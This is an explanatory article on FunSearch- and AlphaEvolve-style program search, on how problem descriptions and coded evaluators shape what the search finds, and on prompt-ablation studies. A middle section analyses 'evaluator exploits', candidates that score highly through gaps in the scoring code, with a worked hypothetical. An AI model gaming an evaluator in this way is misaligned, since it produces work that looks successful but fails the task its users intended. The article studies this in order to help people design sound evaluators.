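# Purpose Descriptions and Coded Evaluators in FunSearch- and AlphaEvolve-Style Program Search

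## What does a user give to FunSearch or AlphaEvolve, and what happens to it?

FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (May 2025) are Google DeepMind systems that search for computer programs. In both, a large language model rewrites existing programs, ordinary code runs and scores each rewrite, and the rewrites that score well become starting points for more. The approach descends from evolutionary algorithms, a much older family of methods that vary a population of solutions, usually at random, and keep the better ones. Because a language model makes the changes here, they tend to resemble what a programmer might try.

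The method suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. The best way to fit 26 circles into a square may be unknown, but a short script can confirm that a given arrangement has no overlaps and add up the radii. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues confined FunSearch to problems of this kind. Progress on an open research problem takes ideas that are both new and correct, but language models often produce plausible errors. A program that tests every proposal can discard them.

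Both systems have produced results that specialists care about. FunSearch found a cap set (a collection of points on a grid with no three in a line) of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the white paper on the later system, reported a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 algorithm takes when applied recursively. AlphaEvolve also wrote a scheduling rule for Google's data centres. The rule recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average, according to Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

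### The three inputs

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve over three months. They write that in the simplest case, a user supplies a problem statement, an initial program and an evaluation function.

The problem statement describes the goal and the scientific problem in natural language. AlphaEvolve adds it to the prompt, the text that the language model reads before it proposes a change. Users can also add equations, code snippets, research papers and advice. We call all writing of this kind *purpose text*, and the language model that reads it the *proposal model*.

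The search starts from an initial program, or seed program. This program must be complete, but it can perform very badly. Functions that return a constant are enough. The user puts special comments around each part that the system may rewrite, and these parts are called editable blocks. The code outside the blocks, called the skeleton, connects the evolved pieces so that the evaluation function can call them. The system is supposed to leave the skeleton unchanged.

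The evaluation function, or evaluator, is code that runs a candidate (a proposed program that has not yet entered the system's store) and returns numbers. Novikov and colleagues write it as a function *h* from a solution to a set of scalar scores, which AlphaEvolve tries to maximize. To minimize a quantity such as running time, the user has *h* return its negative. For mathematical problems, *h* is typically very simple. If the task is to find large graphs with some property, *h* calls the evolved code to generate a graph, checks that the property holds and returns the graph's size. In more complicated cases, *h* may train and test a machine-learning model. AlphaEvolve calls *h* on every candidate and, according to Bäuerle and colleagues, cannot modify it.

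Google's tutorial *Get started with AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* uses the 26-circle task as a small example, with the aim of making the sum of the radii as large as possible. The seed program puts one circle in the centre of the square and arranges others in two rings around it. The editable block contains the function that places the circles. The evaluator runs each candidate and returns the sum of the radii. If circles overlap or extend outside the square, it returns minus infinity and a written explanation of the error. Some of the purpose text is in the seed program, where the placing function opens with a docstring (a plain-language note on what a function does) that gives the goal as maximizing the sum of the radii.

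The seed program also determines what kind of thing the search will produce. For the same problem, a user can set AlphaEvolve to evolve the answer directly as a string, a function that constructs the answer, or a search procedure that looks for the answer within a time limit. Novikov and colleagues suspect that constructing functions work better when the answer is highly symmetric, since such functions tend to be short, and that custom search procedures work better elsewhere. They often chose search procedures for the more than 50 mathematical problems they worked on. Each candidate procedure was given the best construction found so far and a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. The procedures that did well early in a run were good at making large gains from a poor start, and later ones were good at fine-tuning.

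### One turn of the loop

During a run, AlphaEvolve repeats one cycle, often thousands of times. It first draws a parent program, and a few other programs as inspiration, from the program database, which stores the programs scored so far.

If the search always drew the top-scoring program, it would soon get stuck on one idea, so the database has to preserve some variety. FunSearch does this by dividing its programs into islands, which are populations that evolve separately. It periodically empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island. Another technique, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into cells by chosen features, such as length, and keeps the best one in each cell, so an unusual program stays until a similar one scores higher. AlphaEvolve's database draws on both techniques.

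Next, a component called the prompt sampler assembles the prompt, which is where the problem statement enters the loop. Novikov and colleagues give an abbreviated example for a program that trains an image classifier. The example opens with an instruction to act as an expert software developer. It then lists an earlier program and its scores, the current program and its scores (including an accuracy of 0.862), and rules for formatting the reply. It ends with a request for a new idea inspired by expert knowledge of optimization and machine learning.

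The proposal model usually returns a series of edits, each pairing a passage of the current code with its replacement. For short programs, the user can ask for the complete rewritten block instead. In the classifier example, the model raises the number of network blocks from three to six and swaps the optimizer for a variant with weight decay, a standard guard against overfitting. Its response also includes a few sentences on why these changes should help. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent to produce a new candidate.

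The evaluator then runs, which can take seconds or on the order of 100 hours of computing time for a single candidate. To avoid long evaluations of hopeless programs, the user can set up an evaluation cascade, a series of increasingly difficult tests in which a candidate must do well enough on each test to reach the next. The model's explanation of its edit does not affect the score that *h* returns.

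Finally, the system stores the candidate and its results in the database and may later draw it as a parent. FunSearch discards programs that exceed their time or memory limit or produce invalid output instead of storing them. The evaluator influences the search mainly through selection, but the proposal model also sees some of its output, because later prompts display the results next to the programs. Evaluators can also return written comments. According to Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration*, the commercial version of AlphaEvolve automatically appends these to later prompts so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake.

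### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch requires much less writing from the user. Romera-Paredes and colleagues treat the evaluate function as the problem specification. The only other requirement is an initial program, which for the cap set problem was a function that returned zero for every input.

In the FunSearch paper, results improved significantly when the user wrote the program as a skeleton and left only the critical part open to change. One test problem was online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and have to go into as few bins as possible. The skeleton takes each item in turn, scores every bin with enough room, and picks the bin with the highest score. FunSearch evolves only the scoring function. A fixed skeleton rules out some programs, but the model doesn't have to recreate routine code and has fewer opportunities to break it.

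Docstrings, helper functions and imported packages were optional. A FunSearch prompt was essentially two earlier versions of the function, sorted by score and labelled v0 and v1, followed by the header of a version v2 for the model to write. Two examples worked better than one, but adding more brought smaller gains. FunSearch generated new versions with Codey, a code-writing model built on Google's PaLM 2. Romera-Paredes and colleagues preferred a fast model to a slower, better one because their results took about a million samples.

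Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems in a table. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve evolves entire files in any programming language, with up to hundreds of lines of evolved code. FunSearch needed millions of samples, and AlphaEvolve needs thousands. FunSearch's prompts contained only previous solutions as context, whereas AlphaEvolve's include the problem statement and supporting documents, scores and other feedback, and optionally instructions that a language model has suggested for itself.

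The last two differences in the table do not show that more writing leads to fewer samples, because the models changed at the same time. FunSearch used small models and, according to the white paper, gained nothing from larger ones. AlphaEvolve used a mix of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, and it did better as the underlying model improved. A stronger model may need fewer attempts. Perhaps only a stronger model can make good use of a long problem description, in which case the effects of the model and the description are hard to separate.

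An AlphaEvolve evaluator can also return several metrics for the system to optimize at once, whereas FunSearch optimized only one, so a user who cares about both speed and accuracy no longer has to combine them into one number. Novikov and colleagues found that extra metrics often improve results even when the user cares about only one of them. They suspect that programs which excel on different metrics differ in structure, and that including a mix of them in the prompt leads to more varied proposals.

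### AlphaEvolve as a product, and the question it leaves open

AlphaEvolve is now a commercial service. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview in December 2025, and the service became generally available on July 9, 2026. Google runs the proposal models, the program database and the prompt sampler. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the customer is responsible for the evaluator because the right metrics depend heavily on the use case. The customer's own machines fetch candidates, run them and send back the scores. An experiment covers 100 programs by default and 100,000 at most. The models are newer than those in the white paper. The default is Gemini 3.8 Flash for experiments created from September 29, 2026, and changes to Gemini 4 Argon on October 26.

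OpenEvolve is an independent, open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, and ShinkaEvolve is a similar open-source system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. Because their code is open, outside researchers can change one part of the loop and see what happens.

Google's own pages differ slightly on how many inputs the service needs. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists "only two core inputs", the seed program and the evaluator, but the first step of the process it describes also includes a problem definition. In Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the problem description is a required field of up to 5,000 characters, and a separate, optional field holds longer background material. The sample request on that page fills the required field with one short sentence, which asks for the optimization of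 a named function without indicating what a good result would be.

Although a search can run with almost no purpose text, it cannot run on purpose text alone. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* rules out purely natural-language descriptions as a starting point, and the user has to provide working code and metrics to judge it by.

Most users will still write both a problem statement and an evaluator, so they express their intent twice. In the circle-packing tutorial, the two versions match. The docstring asks for the largest sum of radii, and the evaluator returns that sum. Whoever wrote the example had to make them match, because no step in the loop compares the text with the code. A user can describe one goal in the problem statement and reward a slightly different one in the evaluator without noticing, and the search will still run.

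## How do the purpose text and the evaluator each act on the search?

When the problem statement and the evaluator specify different goals, the outcome depends on where each enters the search loop. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports on 67 mathematical problems given to AlphaEvolve. It describes the system as a generator (the language model) and a deterministic evaluator. The user's advice goes only to the generator.

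### A model of the loop

Let T be the purpose text, P the parent programs in one prompt, and c a candidate. Write π(c | T, P) for the probability that the proposal model returns c after reading T and P. Write h(c) for the evaluator's result, which is either a score or a rejection. One turn of the loop then has three steps:

1. The database draws parents P, favouring programs with a high h.
2. The proposal model returns a candidate c with probability π(c | T, P).
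3. The evaluator computes h(c). The system discards c if h rejects it, and otherwise stores c with its score.

At the end of the run, the user takes the stored program with the highest h.

The purpose text T appears only in step 2. Changing it can change how often the model proposes a program, but not the program's score. The evaluator is used in steps 1 and 3 and in the final choice. It also affects step 2 through the prompt, because it influences which parents appear there. AlphaEvolve also includes the parents' scores, while FunSearch leaves them out and only labels the second parent an improved version of the first.

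FunSearch's rule for drawing parents shows how strong the evaluator's influence on step 2 can be. Romera-Paredes and colleagues group programs with identical scores on every test input into clusters. The chance of drawing cluster i is

p_i = exp(s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ),

where s_i is the cluster's score and τ is a temperature. The temperature starts at 0.1, falls steadily towards zero as an island takes in 30,000 programs, and then returns to 0.1. Suppose that a run tests only one dimension of the cap set problem. Even at the highest temperature, a cluster whose cap set has one more point is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely to supply a parent. Variety has to come mostly from the separate islands.

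Both teams ran experiments that removed this influence. In a version of FunSearch without evolution, Romera-Paredes and colleagues sent the initial prompt repeatedly and picked the best program at the end. In the notation above, P stays fixed and h only picks the winner. The task was to find a large admissible set, a collection of vectors used to build large cap sets in higher dimensions. The full system found a set of the maximum size in two of five runs, and the version without evolution never did. Novikov and colleagues made the same change to AlphaEvolve on two problems and got significantly worse results on both. An evaluator that only filters the final results is therefore much less useful than one that also picks the parents.

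Romera-Paredes and colleagues also tried a generator that no text could influence. They replaced the language model with random edits from a hand-written list and kept the skeleton and the evaluator. Every run stalled at least 240 vectors short of the maximum size of 3,003, even after more than 50 million programs. The results were still better than the researchers expected, which they took as a sign of how much the skeleton and the evolutionary procedure contribute. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of purpose text, because it also removed the model's knowledge of programming.

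The model above assumes that T is fixed and that h is ordinary code, but neither is always true. AlphaEvolve can vary T during a run. Users can supply alternative wordings, from which the system chooses at random, and a language model can write additional instructions, which evolve in a separate database. If a language model does some of the grading, its grading instructions are text that acts through h.

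### Two senses of "determine"

In one sense, the evaluator h alone determines the result, because it sets the standard for the best program. If h ranks one program in the database above another, no wording in the prompt can reverse their order.

It can also mean determining which program a search finds within its budget. This depends on both T and h, because the evaluator can select only from what the model has proposed. For example, Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran their eight-dimensional cap set experiment 140 times, and only 4 runs found a set of 512 points. In the other 136, the evaluator would have ranked a program that produced such a set first, but the model never proposed one.

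Changing the model can change what a search finds even if the text and the evaluator stay the same. On a problem about autocorrelation inequalities, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one. On a harder problem, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions. The text also affects the search, and they report that expert advice in the prompt almost always led to significantly better results.

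Evaluators that give the same answer the top score can still differ in what they help the search find. One of the 67 problems asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. Georgiev and colleagues used a continuous score based on the distances between cylinders, and the search was faster and more successful than with the obvious evaluator, which counts the touching cylinders and gives minus infinity to illegal arrangements. A perfect arrangement should score highest under either evaluator, but only the continuous score ranks a near miss above a distant one, which makes the near miss more likely to become a parent.

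Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch works best when scores show how much a program has improved. They exclude theorem proving because it is unclear how to score a partial proof.

### The cap set specification, line by line

Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a program for the cap set problem that is short enough to examine piece by piece. The problem is set on a grid whose points are vectors of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different vectors lie in a line if they add to zero modulo 3 in every position. In eight dimensions, there are 3^8 = 6,561 vectors to choose from.

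The specification has three main functions. `priority` gives each vector a number, and it is the only function that evolves. `solve` sorts the vectors by that number and goes down the list, adding each vector that doesn't break the cap set rule. `evaluate` checks the finished set and returns its size, or returns nothing if the set is invalid.

Removing the validity check from `evaluate` would change nothing, because `solve` already skips every vector that would break the rule. The full version in the paper's supplement has no separate check. If `evaluate` kept its check but `solve` lost its test, `solve` would add all 6,561 vectors every time, and `evaluate` would reject every candidate, including the seed program. If both were removed, every working program would score 6,561, almost 13 times the record. The docstring would still read "Finds large cap sets," and the model might go on writing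 sensible priority functions, but they would score the same as bad ones.

`evaluate` steers the search towards large cap sets by returning each valid set's size as its score. If it returned 1 for every valid set, all programs would tie and fall into a single cluster. FunSearch favours shorter programs within a cluster, so the search would drift towards short functions instead of large cap sets, and the seed program, which only returns zero, would be hard to beat.

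The greedy skeleton, `solve`, supplies the construction procedure, which the model would otherwise have to write itself. The seed gives every vector the same priority, so the full version of `solve` takes the vectors in lexicographic order. It accepts every vector made up of 0s and 1s and skips every vector containing a 2, because each of these would complete a forbidden triple with two vectors already in the set. In eight dimensions, this produces a valid cap set of 2^8 = 256 points, half the size of the record, before evolution begins.

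The skeleton can also still build any of the largest cap sets. A priority function that returns 1 for the members of such a set and 0 for everything else would make `solve` build exactly that set. The skeleton does limit the kind of program that can produce it. In the admissible set experiments, Romera-Paredes and colleagues tried a version in which the model had to write code that output the whole ordered list of vectors. None of its runs found a set of the maximum size, and the researchers name the skeleton and evolution as the two particularly critical components.

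Deleting the docstring "Finds large cap sets." would not change any program's score. It could only affect π. The size of that effect is unknown, because the paper's experiments never remove the docstring.

The prompt contains little other purpose text. FunSearch strips out `solve` and `evaluate` before it calls the model, so the prompt omits the validity check, the scoring rule and the greedy procedure. It contains only the two earlier versions of `priority`, the header of the new one, the import lines and a few short docstrings. None of this text defines a cap set, so the model has to rely on what it learned about the term in training or on useful patterns in the earlier versions of `priority`.

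Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model makes little use of context about the problem, and describe it as "a source of diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas". Their interpretation concerns a 2023 code model with a prompt that offered very little context, so it may not hold for a stronger model given several pages of background.

### The same wish as text and as code

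In their work on matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues expressed one requirement both ways. The rule for multiplying two matrices of a given size corresponds to a fixed three-dimensional array of numbers, called a tensor. If this tensor equals a sum of R simple terms,

M = u₁⊗v₁⊗w₁ + … + u_R⊗v_R⊗w_R,

where each term combines three vectors, then R multiplications of single numbers are enough to multiply the matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved programs that look for such sums by numerical optimization. They start from random vectors and adjust the entries until the sum comes close to M.

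But a sum that only approximates the target gives slightly wrong products. If an exact solution needs the entry 0.5, an optimizer might stop at 0.4998. Novikov and colleagues used natural language in the prompt to ask for near-integral solutions. They also had the evaluator round every entry to the nearest integer or half-integer. A program's score depended on the smallest R it achieved for each matrix size and on the share of random starts that achieved it.

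Only the rounding can guarantee an exact result, because rounded entries are exact numbers and the sum either equals M or doesn't. A program that produces entries far from any half-integer, despite the request in the prompt, will usually fail once the evaluator rounds them. Removing the request might make the search take longer, but every accepted solution would still be exact. If the evaluator didn't round, it would have to accept sums that match M to within some tolerance, however clear the prompt's request for whole numbers.

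One of the evolved programs penalizes entries far from integers and half-integers, with a weight that starts at zero and rises during the optimization. The idea may have come from the prompt. But the evaluator would have favoured a program with such a penalty wherever the idea came from, so the published code can't show how much the prompt contributed.

Some wishes are harder to put into code. After FunSearch had found a program for a full-size admissible set in 12 dimensions, Romera-Paredes and colleagues wanted a version that they could understand. They continued the search with a new score,

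s(A) = |A| − 10⁻⁶ · s_I(A),

where |A| is the size of the set. The second term counts the vectors that the skeleton left out even though their priority was higher than that of some vector in the set. The researchers' intuition was that a function which describes the set tightly, with few such exceptions, would be easier to interpret.

The weight is small enough that the new term only separates programs whose sets are equally large. There are 3^12 = 531,441 vectors in 12 dimensions, so the penalty is always below 0.54, and losing even one vector from the set lowers the score by more than any gain in tidiness could raise it.

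The resulting function was longer, but it helped the researchers notice a symmetry. They then rewrote the skeleton to search only for symmetric sets, which led to further records. The evaluator could guarantee a better count of exceptions, but people had to read the code to find out whether the program had become easier to understand.

### A worked example with an exploit

An evaluator exploit is a candidate that scores well through a gap in the evaluator without doing the intended task. Georgiev and colleagues encountered such exploits when an evaluator had to use a discrete approximation of a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere. A candidate could then satisfy the approximation but not the condition.

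As a hypothetical example, suppose the intended solution to a problem scores 0.90 and an exploit scores 1.00. With a vague problem statement, the model proposes the intended solution in 0.05% of samples and the exploit in 1%. With a careful statement, it proposes the intended solution in 1% of samples and the exploit in 0.01%. If the samples are independent and each has probability p of being a given program, the chance that the program appears at least once in N samples is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

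| Samples | Exploit appears, vague text | Exploit appears, careful text | Intended solution appears, vague text | Intended solution appears, careful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 5% | 63% |
| 5,000 | nearly 100% | 39% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The exploit scores higher than the intended solution, so it wins every run in which it appears. With 5,000 samples, the intended solution wins about 61% of runs under the careful text and almost none under the vague text. With a million samples, it wins almost none under either text.

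Careful wording makes the exploit 100 times rarer, so the search needs about 100 times as many samples to find it. The search has an even chance of having found the exploit after 69 samples with the vague text and after about 6,900 with the careful text. That delay could protect a typical AlphaEvolve run, which uses thousands of samples, but it would not help a FunSearch run that uses a million.

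Suppose the user repairs the evaluator so that it rejects the exploit. With 5,000 samples, the search then finds the intended solution in about 92% of runs with the vague text and in nearly all runs with the careful text. The wording matters more when the budget is small. With 100 samples, the search finds the intended solution in 5% of runs with the vague text and 63% with the careful text.

The calculation assumes that the samples are independent, which holds when every prompt is the same, as in the experiments without evolution. In a normal run, an exploit that enters the database can become a parent. Under FunSearch's rule for drawing clusters, a cluster scoring 1.00 is at first about 2.7 times as likely to supply a parent as one scoring 0.90, and about 22,000 times as likely once the temperature has fallen to a tenth of its starting value. FunSearch also restarts islands every four hours,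 which can spread the exploit further. If the prompt labels the exploit as an improved version, the model will probably write variations on it, even if the problem statement is careful, and the 0.01% rate would no longer apply.

Before the exploit first appears, the parents could raise or lower the rate at which the model writes it. A program that partly exploits the gap might score 0.92, become a parent and lead the model to the full exploit. Parents that solve the problem properly might lead the model to write similar programs, making the exploit rarer than 0.01%.

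The result for a million samples also depends on the assumed exploit rate. If careful wording reduced the exploit to one sample in a trillion, a million independent samples would have a one-in-a-million chance of including it. The purpose text would then protect the search in practice, although the evaluator would still rank the exploit first if it appeared.

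## How much does changing the purpose text change what is found?

The worked example used invented rates, assuming that careful wording makes the intended solution 20 times as common and the exploit 100 times rarer. Measuring the real rates requires changing the wording while keeping the evaluator fixed. A handful of teams have run experiments close to this, most of them comparing a short prompt with a longer one. The added text often helped, but in some cases it made no difference or made the results worse.

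### AlphaEvolve with less text

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time on two problems, the matrix multiplication task and the kissing number problem, which asks how many non-overlapping unit spheres can touch a central unit sphere. In the "No context in the prompt" setting, they left out all explicit context, which includes most of what a user would write as purpose text.

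The white paper plots score against the share of the computing budget spent, averaging three independent runs per setting. It concludes from these curves that the context significantly improves results on both problems. The size of the improvement is hard to determine because the paper gives no final scores for the ablations. The plotted score also combines several targets, so a gap between two curves doesn't translate into a number of multiplications or spheres.

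The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of stating the purpose. The white paper doesn't list what stayed in the prompt, but prompts normally include earlier programs, usually with their scores. On the matrix problem, the seed program included a function that measures how far a sum of terms is from the target tensor. A model given this function and the scores of earlier programs can work out much of the goal, so the ablation measures what explanation adds to the code and scores. It also removes the goal, the background and the advice together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

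In a second ablation, run only on the matrix problem, Novikov and colleagues switched off meta prompt evolution, in which a language model writes extra instructions that evolve alongside the programs. They hoped this technique would allow better results than a human prompt writer could get, and the search did worse without it.

The white paper doesn't explain how the system scores a set of instructions. If it uses the scores of the programs they lead to, as the analogy with programs suggests, then the evaluator selects part of the text too. Instructions that produce high scores would survive whether or not they describe what the user wants. The user's problem statement wouldn't change, but the model would read it alongside instructions selected for their scores. The ablation is evidence that such instructions help, but it provides little evidence about descriptions that people write.

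### Adding a problem description

Bömer, Koltermann and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Develop Heuristics for Emerging Optimization Problems*. They started from Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), a FunSearch-like system in which the model writes a short explanation of its idea along with each program. EoH's prompts describe the task only briefly. Bömer and colleagues thought this might be enough for famous problems but not for obscure ones, so they added a longer description and called the result Contextual Evolution of Heuristics (CEoH).

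The test problem comes from warehouses that store pallets in lanes, where a robot can reach only the outermost pallet of each lane. Some pallets block others with higher priority, and the task is to clear all blockages in as few moves as possible. The problem is new and little studied, so the models' training data probably included little or no code for it. The evolved function rates every layout that one move can produce. A fixed program then makes the move that leads to the best-rated layout, and repeats.

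The added text explained how the input data represent a warehouse, gave examples of inputs and outputs, and told the model to analyse all this thoroughly. The evaluator was the same with and without the description. It tested each function on ten layouts and computed

F = (1/10) Σ (mᵢ − bᵢ) / bᵢ,

where mᵢ is the number of moves that the function needed for layout i, and bᵢ is a lower bound on the moves that any solution needs. A score of 0.2 means 20% more moves than the bound on average, so lower is better. An unsolved layout counted as 100 moves. The average bound was 11.8, so a single failure added roughly 0.75 to the score.

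Bömer and colleagues ran each version ten times with each of five models, using 1,600 prompts per run after the initial population. The description clearly helped Gemma2, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-V3, which produced better heuristics more consistently. Two versions of GPT-4o got below 27% with or without the description, except in two poor runs that both lacked it. The August 2024 version generally did worse with the description.

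Bömer and colleagues suggest that a lot of explicit information can restrict a large model's use of what it already knows. The vocabulary of the generated programs fits this idea. Research on a related problem, sorting containers in ports, uses the word "stacks" where the warehouse description uses "lanes". Without the description, the August version of GPT-4o wrote "stack" 86,291 times and "lane" 22 times, although no prompt contained the word "stack". With the description, it wrote "stack" 63 times and "lane" 121,059 times. The other models showed a similar pattern. Although the description almost completely changed what this version of GPT-4o wrote, its scores changed only slightly, and for the worse.

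Size alone doesn't explain which models benefited. The small models Gemma2 (27 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion) gained, but so did DeepSeek-V3 (685 billion). The results count against the idea that only a strong model can use a long description.

The best heuristic came from Qwen2.5-Coder with the description and scored 12.5%. The best one without the description came from GPT-4o and scored 14.3%. On ten new layouts of the same kind, their scores rose to 30.8% and 33.9%. In larger warehouses with nine such bays, the order reversed. GPT-4o's heuristic needed 3.1% more moves than the bound, while Qwen2.5-Coder's needed 27% more. The two heuristics came from different models, so the reversal may have nothing to do with the description. Still, which prompt appears to work better can depend on the layouts in the evaluator.

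### Describing the problem or showing the algorithm

In a follow-up, *Algorithmic Prompt-Augmentation for Efficient LLM-Based Heuristic Design for A\* Search*, Bömer, Koltermann and colleagues (2026) separated two kinds of added text. A\* is a standard search algorithm that first explores the state with the lowest total of moves made so far plus an estimate of the moves still needed. The evolved function supplies the estimate.

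The researchers compared four prompts. The baseline had only the brief task description, the second added a problem description, the third added the code of the A* algorithm, and the fourth added both. The code included the main loop and the functions that recognize the goal, generate possible moves and calculate the value of a solution. The third and fourth prompts therefore showed the model much of the code that defines success, whereas FunSearch removes the evaluator from its prompts.

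The test problems were the warehouse task again and a sliding puzzle on a 20 × 20 grid, where the player restores the order of the tiles by moving them into an empty cell. Researchers have studied sliding puzzles since the 1980s, and many heuristics for them are public. The team used three of the earlier models, with ten runs per prompt on the warehouse task and five on the puzzle.

On the warehouse task, adding the A* code improved both the best and the median result for every model. Adding the problem description instead gave strong results for Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-4o but unstable ones for Gemma2. Using both worked best, and several runs matched an optimal solver's score of 0.0815 on the same layouts. Qwen2.5-Coder's runs suggest that the combination worked because the two additions helped in different ways. With the code, the model wrote fairly good heuristics early but then had trouble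 improving them, while with the description it started no better than the baseline but found improvements more reliably.

The results were different for the sliding puzzle. Qwen2.5-Coder gained a lot from the code and produced the best heuristic, with a score of 0.445 (lower is better), but the problem description didn't help it, and adding both did no better than adding the code alone. GPT-4o improved moderately with added text but never scored below 0.6. Gemma2 produced competitive heuristics in only a few runs, all with the problem description. The difference is likely because the models already knew what a sliding puzzle is, but not how the program would use their function, which the code showed. This explanation is tentative because each setting had only five runs.

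The table shows the effect of adding only the problem description in the two studies.

| Problem and use of the evolved function | Model | Effect of the problem description |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, choosing each move directly | Gemma2 | Helped |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder | Helped |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | Helped |
| | GPT-4o, August 2024 | Generally hurt |
| | GPT-4o, November 2024 | Little difference |
| Warehouse, guiding A* | Gemma2 | Unstable results |
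| | Qwen2.5-Coder | Helped |
| | GPT-4o, August 2024 | Helped |
| Sliding puzzle, guiding A* | Gemma2 | Helped in a few runs |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder | No improvement |
| | GPT-4o, August 2024 | Moderate improvement |

Describing the warehouse problem to the August version of GPT-4o hurt its results when the function it wrote chose the moves directly, but helped when the function guided A*. So the harm in the first study can't be explained by the model and the problem alone.

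### Longer prompts cost more

Both studies gave every version the same number of prompts, which favours versions with longer prompts and replies. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and users usually pay by the token. On the warehouse task in the A* study, the average prompt and reply came to 1,305 tokens for the baseline and 2,438 with both additions, so the baseline could have made about 87% more attempts with the same number of tokens. Bömer and colleagues report the token counts but didn't compare the versions at equal token use, so part of the gain may come from the larger token budget.

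The same problem affects comparisons between search methods. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) analysed 600 logged runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks, all using GPT-5 mini. Each evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, because the prompt included the current program and part of the program database. Writing a program from the task description alone used about 4,000 to 6,000. Studies that let both methods generate the same number of programs therefore give evolution roughly six times as many tokens.

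After matching the token budgets and removing programs that had exploited the scoring code, Oved and colleagues found that evolution beat independent samples by 5% or less on 12 of 15 combinations of task and system. It led by 23 to 28% on the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem of arranging points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. On this problem, editing a good program kept improving the results.

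When the model saw no parent programs and the evaluator only picked the best of its independent samples, a task description and the model's own knowledge were almost enough to match evolution on four of the five tasks. FunSearch without evolution did much worse on admissible sets in 2023, but it used a weaker model and a prompt with hardly any description, and the problem was different. Oved and colleagues didn't vary the description, so their results can't separate its contribution from the model's. The evolutionary runs were also still improving at the largest budget compared, while sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks, so the researchers treat evolution's margins as lower bounds.

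### Less machinery around the model

In *SimpleEvol*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the human-designed framework a search needs. Their system has no islands and no separate prompts for combining or mutating programs. Each turn, the model reads the task description and a short history of earlier attempts, then writes a new heuristic with a brief explanation. The system runs the heuristic and adds its score, running time and any errors to the history, which it regularly condenses into notes.

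Zhu and colleagues compared SimpleEvol with FunSearch, EoH and a more elaborate system called ReEvo, allowing each 820 heuristics per run. One task was the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. With GPT-5 mini and 50 cities, SimpleEvol's tours were on average 4.77% longer than the reference solutions. This gap was 5.50% for FunSearch, 6.76% for EoH and 7.98% for ReEvo. SimpleEvol also had the smallest gap at 100 and 200 cities, and at all three sizes of a vehicle-routing problem.

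At least with this model, a search doesn't need EoH's instructions on when to combine ideas and when to adjust parameters. Every version of SimpleEvol kept the task description, so this result doesn't show how short the purpose text can be. The travelling salesman problem is also so well known that its name alone would convey most of the goal.

The researchers removed other text from the prompt in tests with the weaker GPT-4.1 nano on 50 cities. The average gap was 10.00% for the complete system, 13.24% without the condensed notes and 14.56% without the best program so far. On the routing problem, the corresponding gaps were 3.08%, 7.38% and 11.49%. The search had produced all of the removed text, so none of it came from the user, and much of its value lay in showing the model what had scored well.

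### Expert advice

A description states the problem, while advice suggests how to solve it. Georgiev and colleagues found that expert advice almost always helped AlphaEvolve. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) cites Georgiev and colleagues' observation that telling the system about a theorem can determine whether it improves a bound or gets stuck.

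Gideoni and colleagues tested the effect of prompt advice on packing 26 circles into a square. They ran ShinkaEvolve three times with its standard prompt and three times with a minimal one, keeping the seed program and all other settings the same. The standard prompt gives the best known sum of radii, 2.635, and adds expert hints, such as varying the circle sizes, considering the corners and edges, and using a particular optimization package. The minimal prompt asks for 26 non-overlapping circles with the largest possible sum of radii, specifies the output format and includes the code that checks for overlaps. Both prompts make the goal clear, so the comparison mainly tests the advice.

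ShinkaEvolve reached the best result reported for the system in all three runs with the hints and in one of three with the minimal prompt. This is weak evidence by itself, because if the prompt made no difference and four of the six runs succeeded, all three runs with hints would be among the successes one time in five.

The same hints seem to have hurt two simpler methods. The first draws independent programs from the model and keeps the best. Its sum fell from 2.632 with the minimal prompt to 2.626 with ShinkaEvolve's prompt. The second shows the model a few random programs that ran successfully and asks for new ones. Its sum fell from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that somebody wrote the hints after seeing ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. A warning about an error that one method makes half the time is little help to a method that mostly makes other errors, and it may distract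 the model. Each method was run only once with ShinkaEvolve's prompt, so chance could explain part of the difference.

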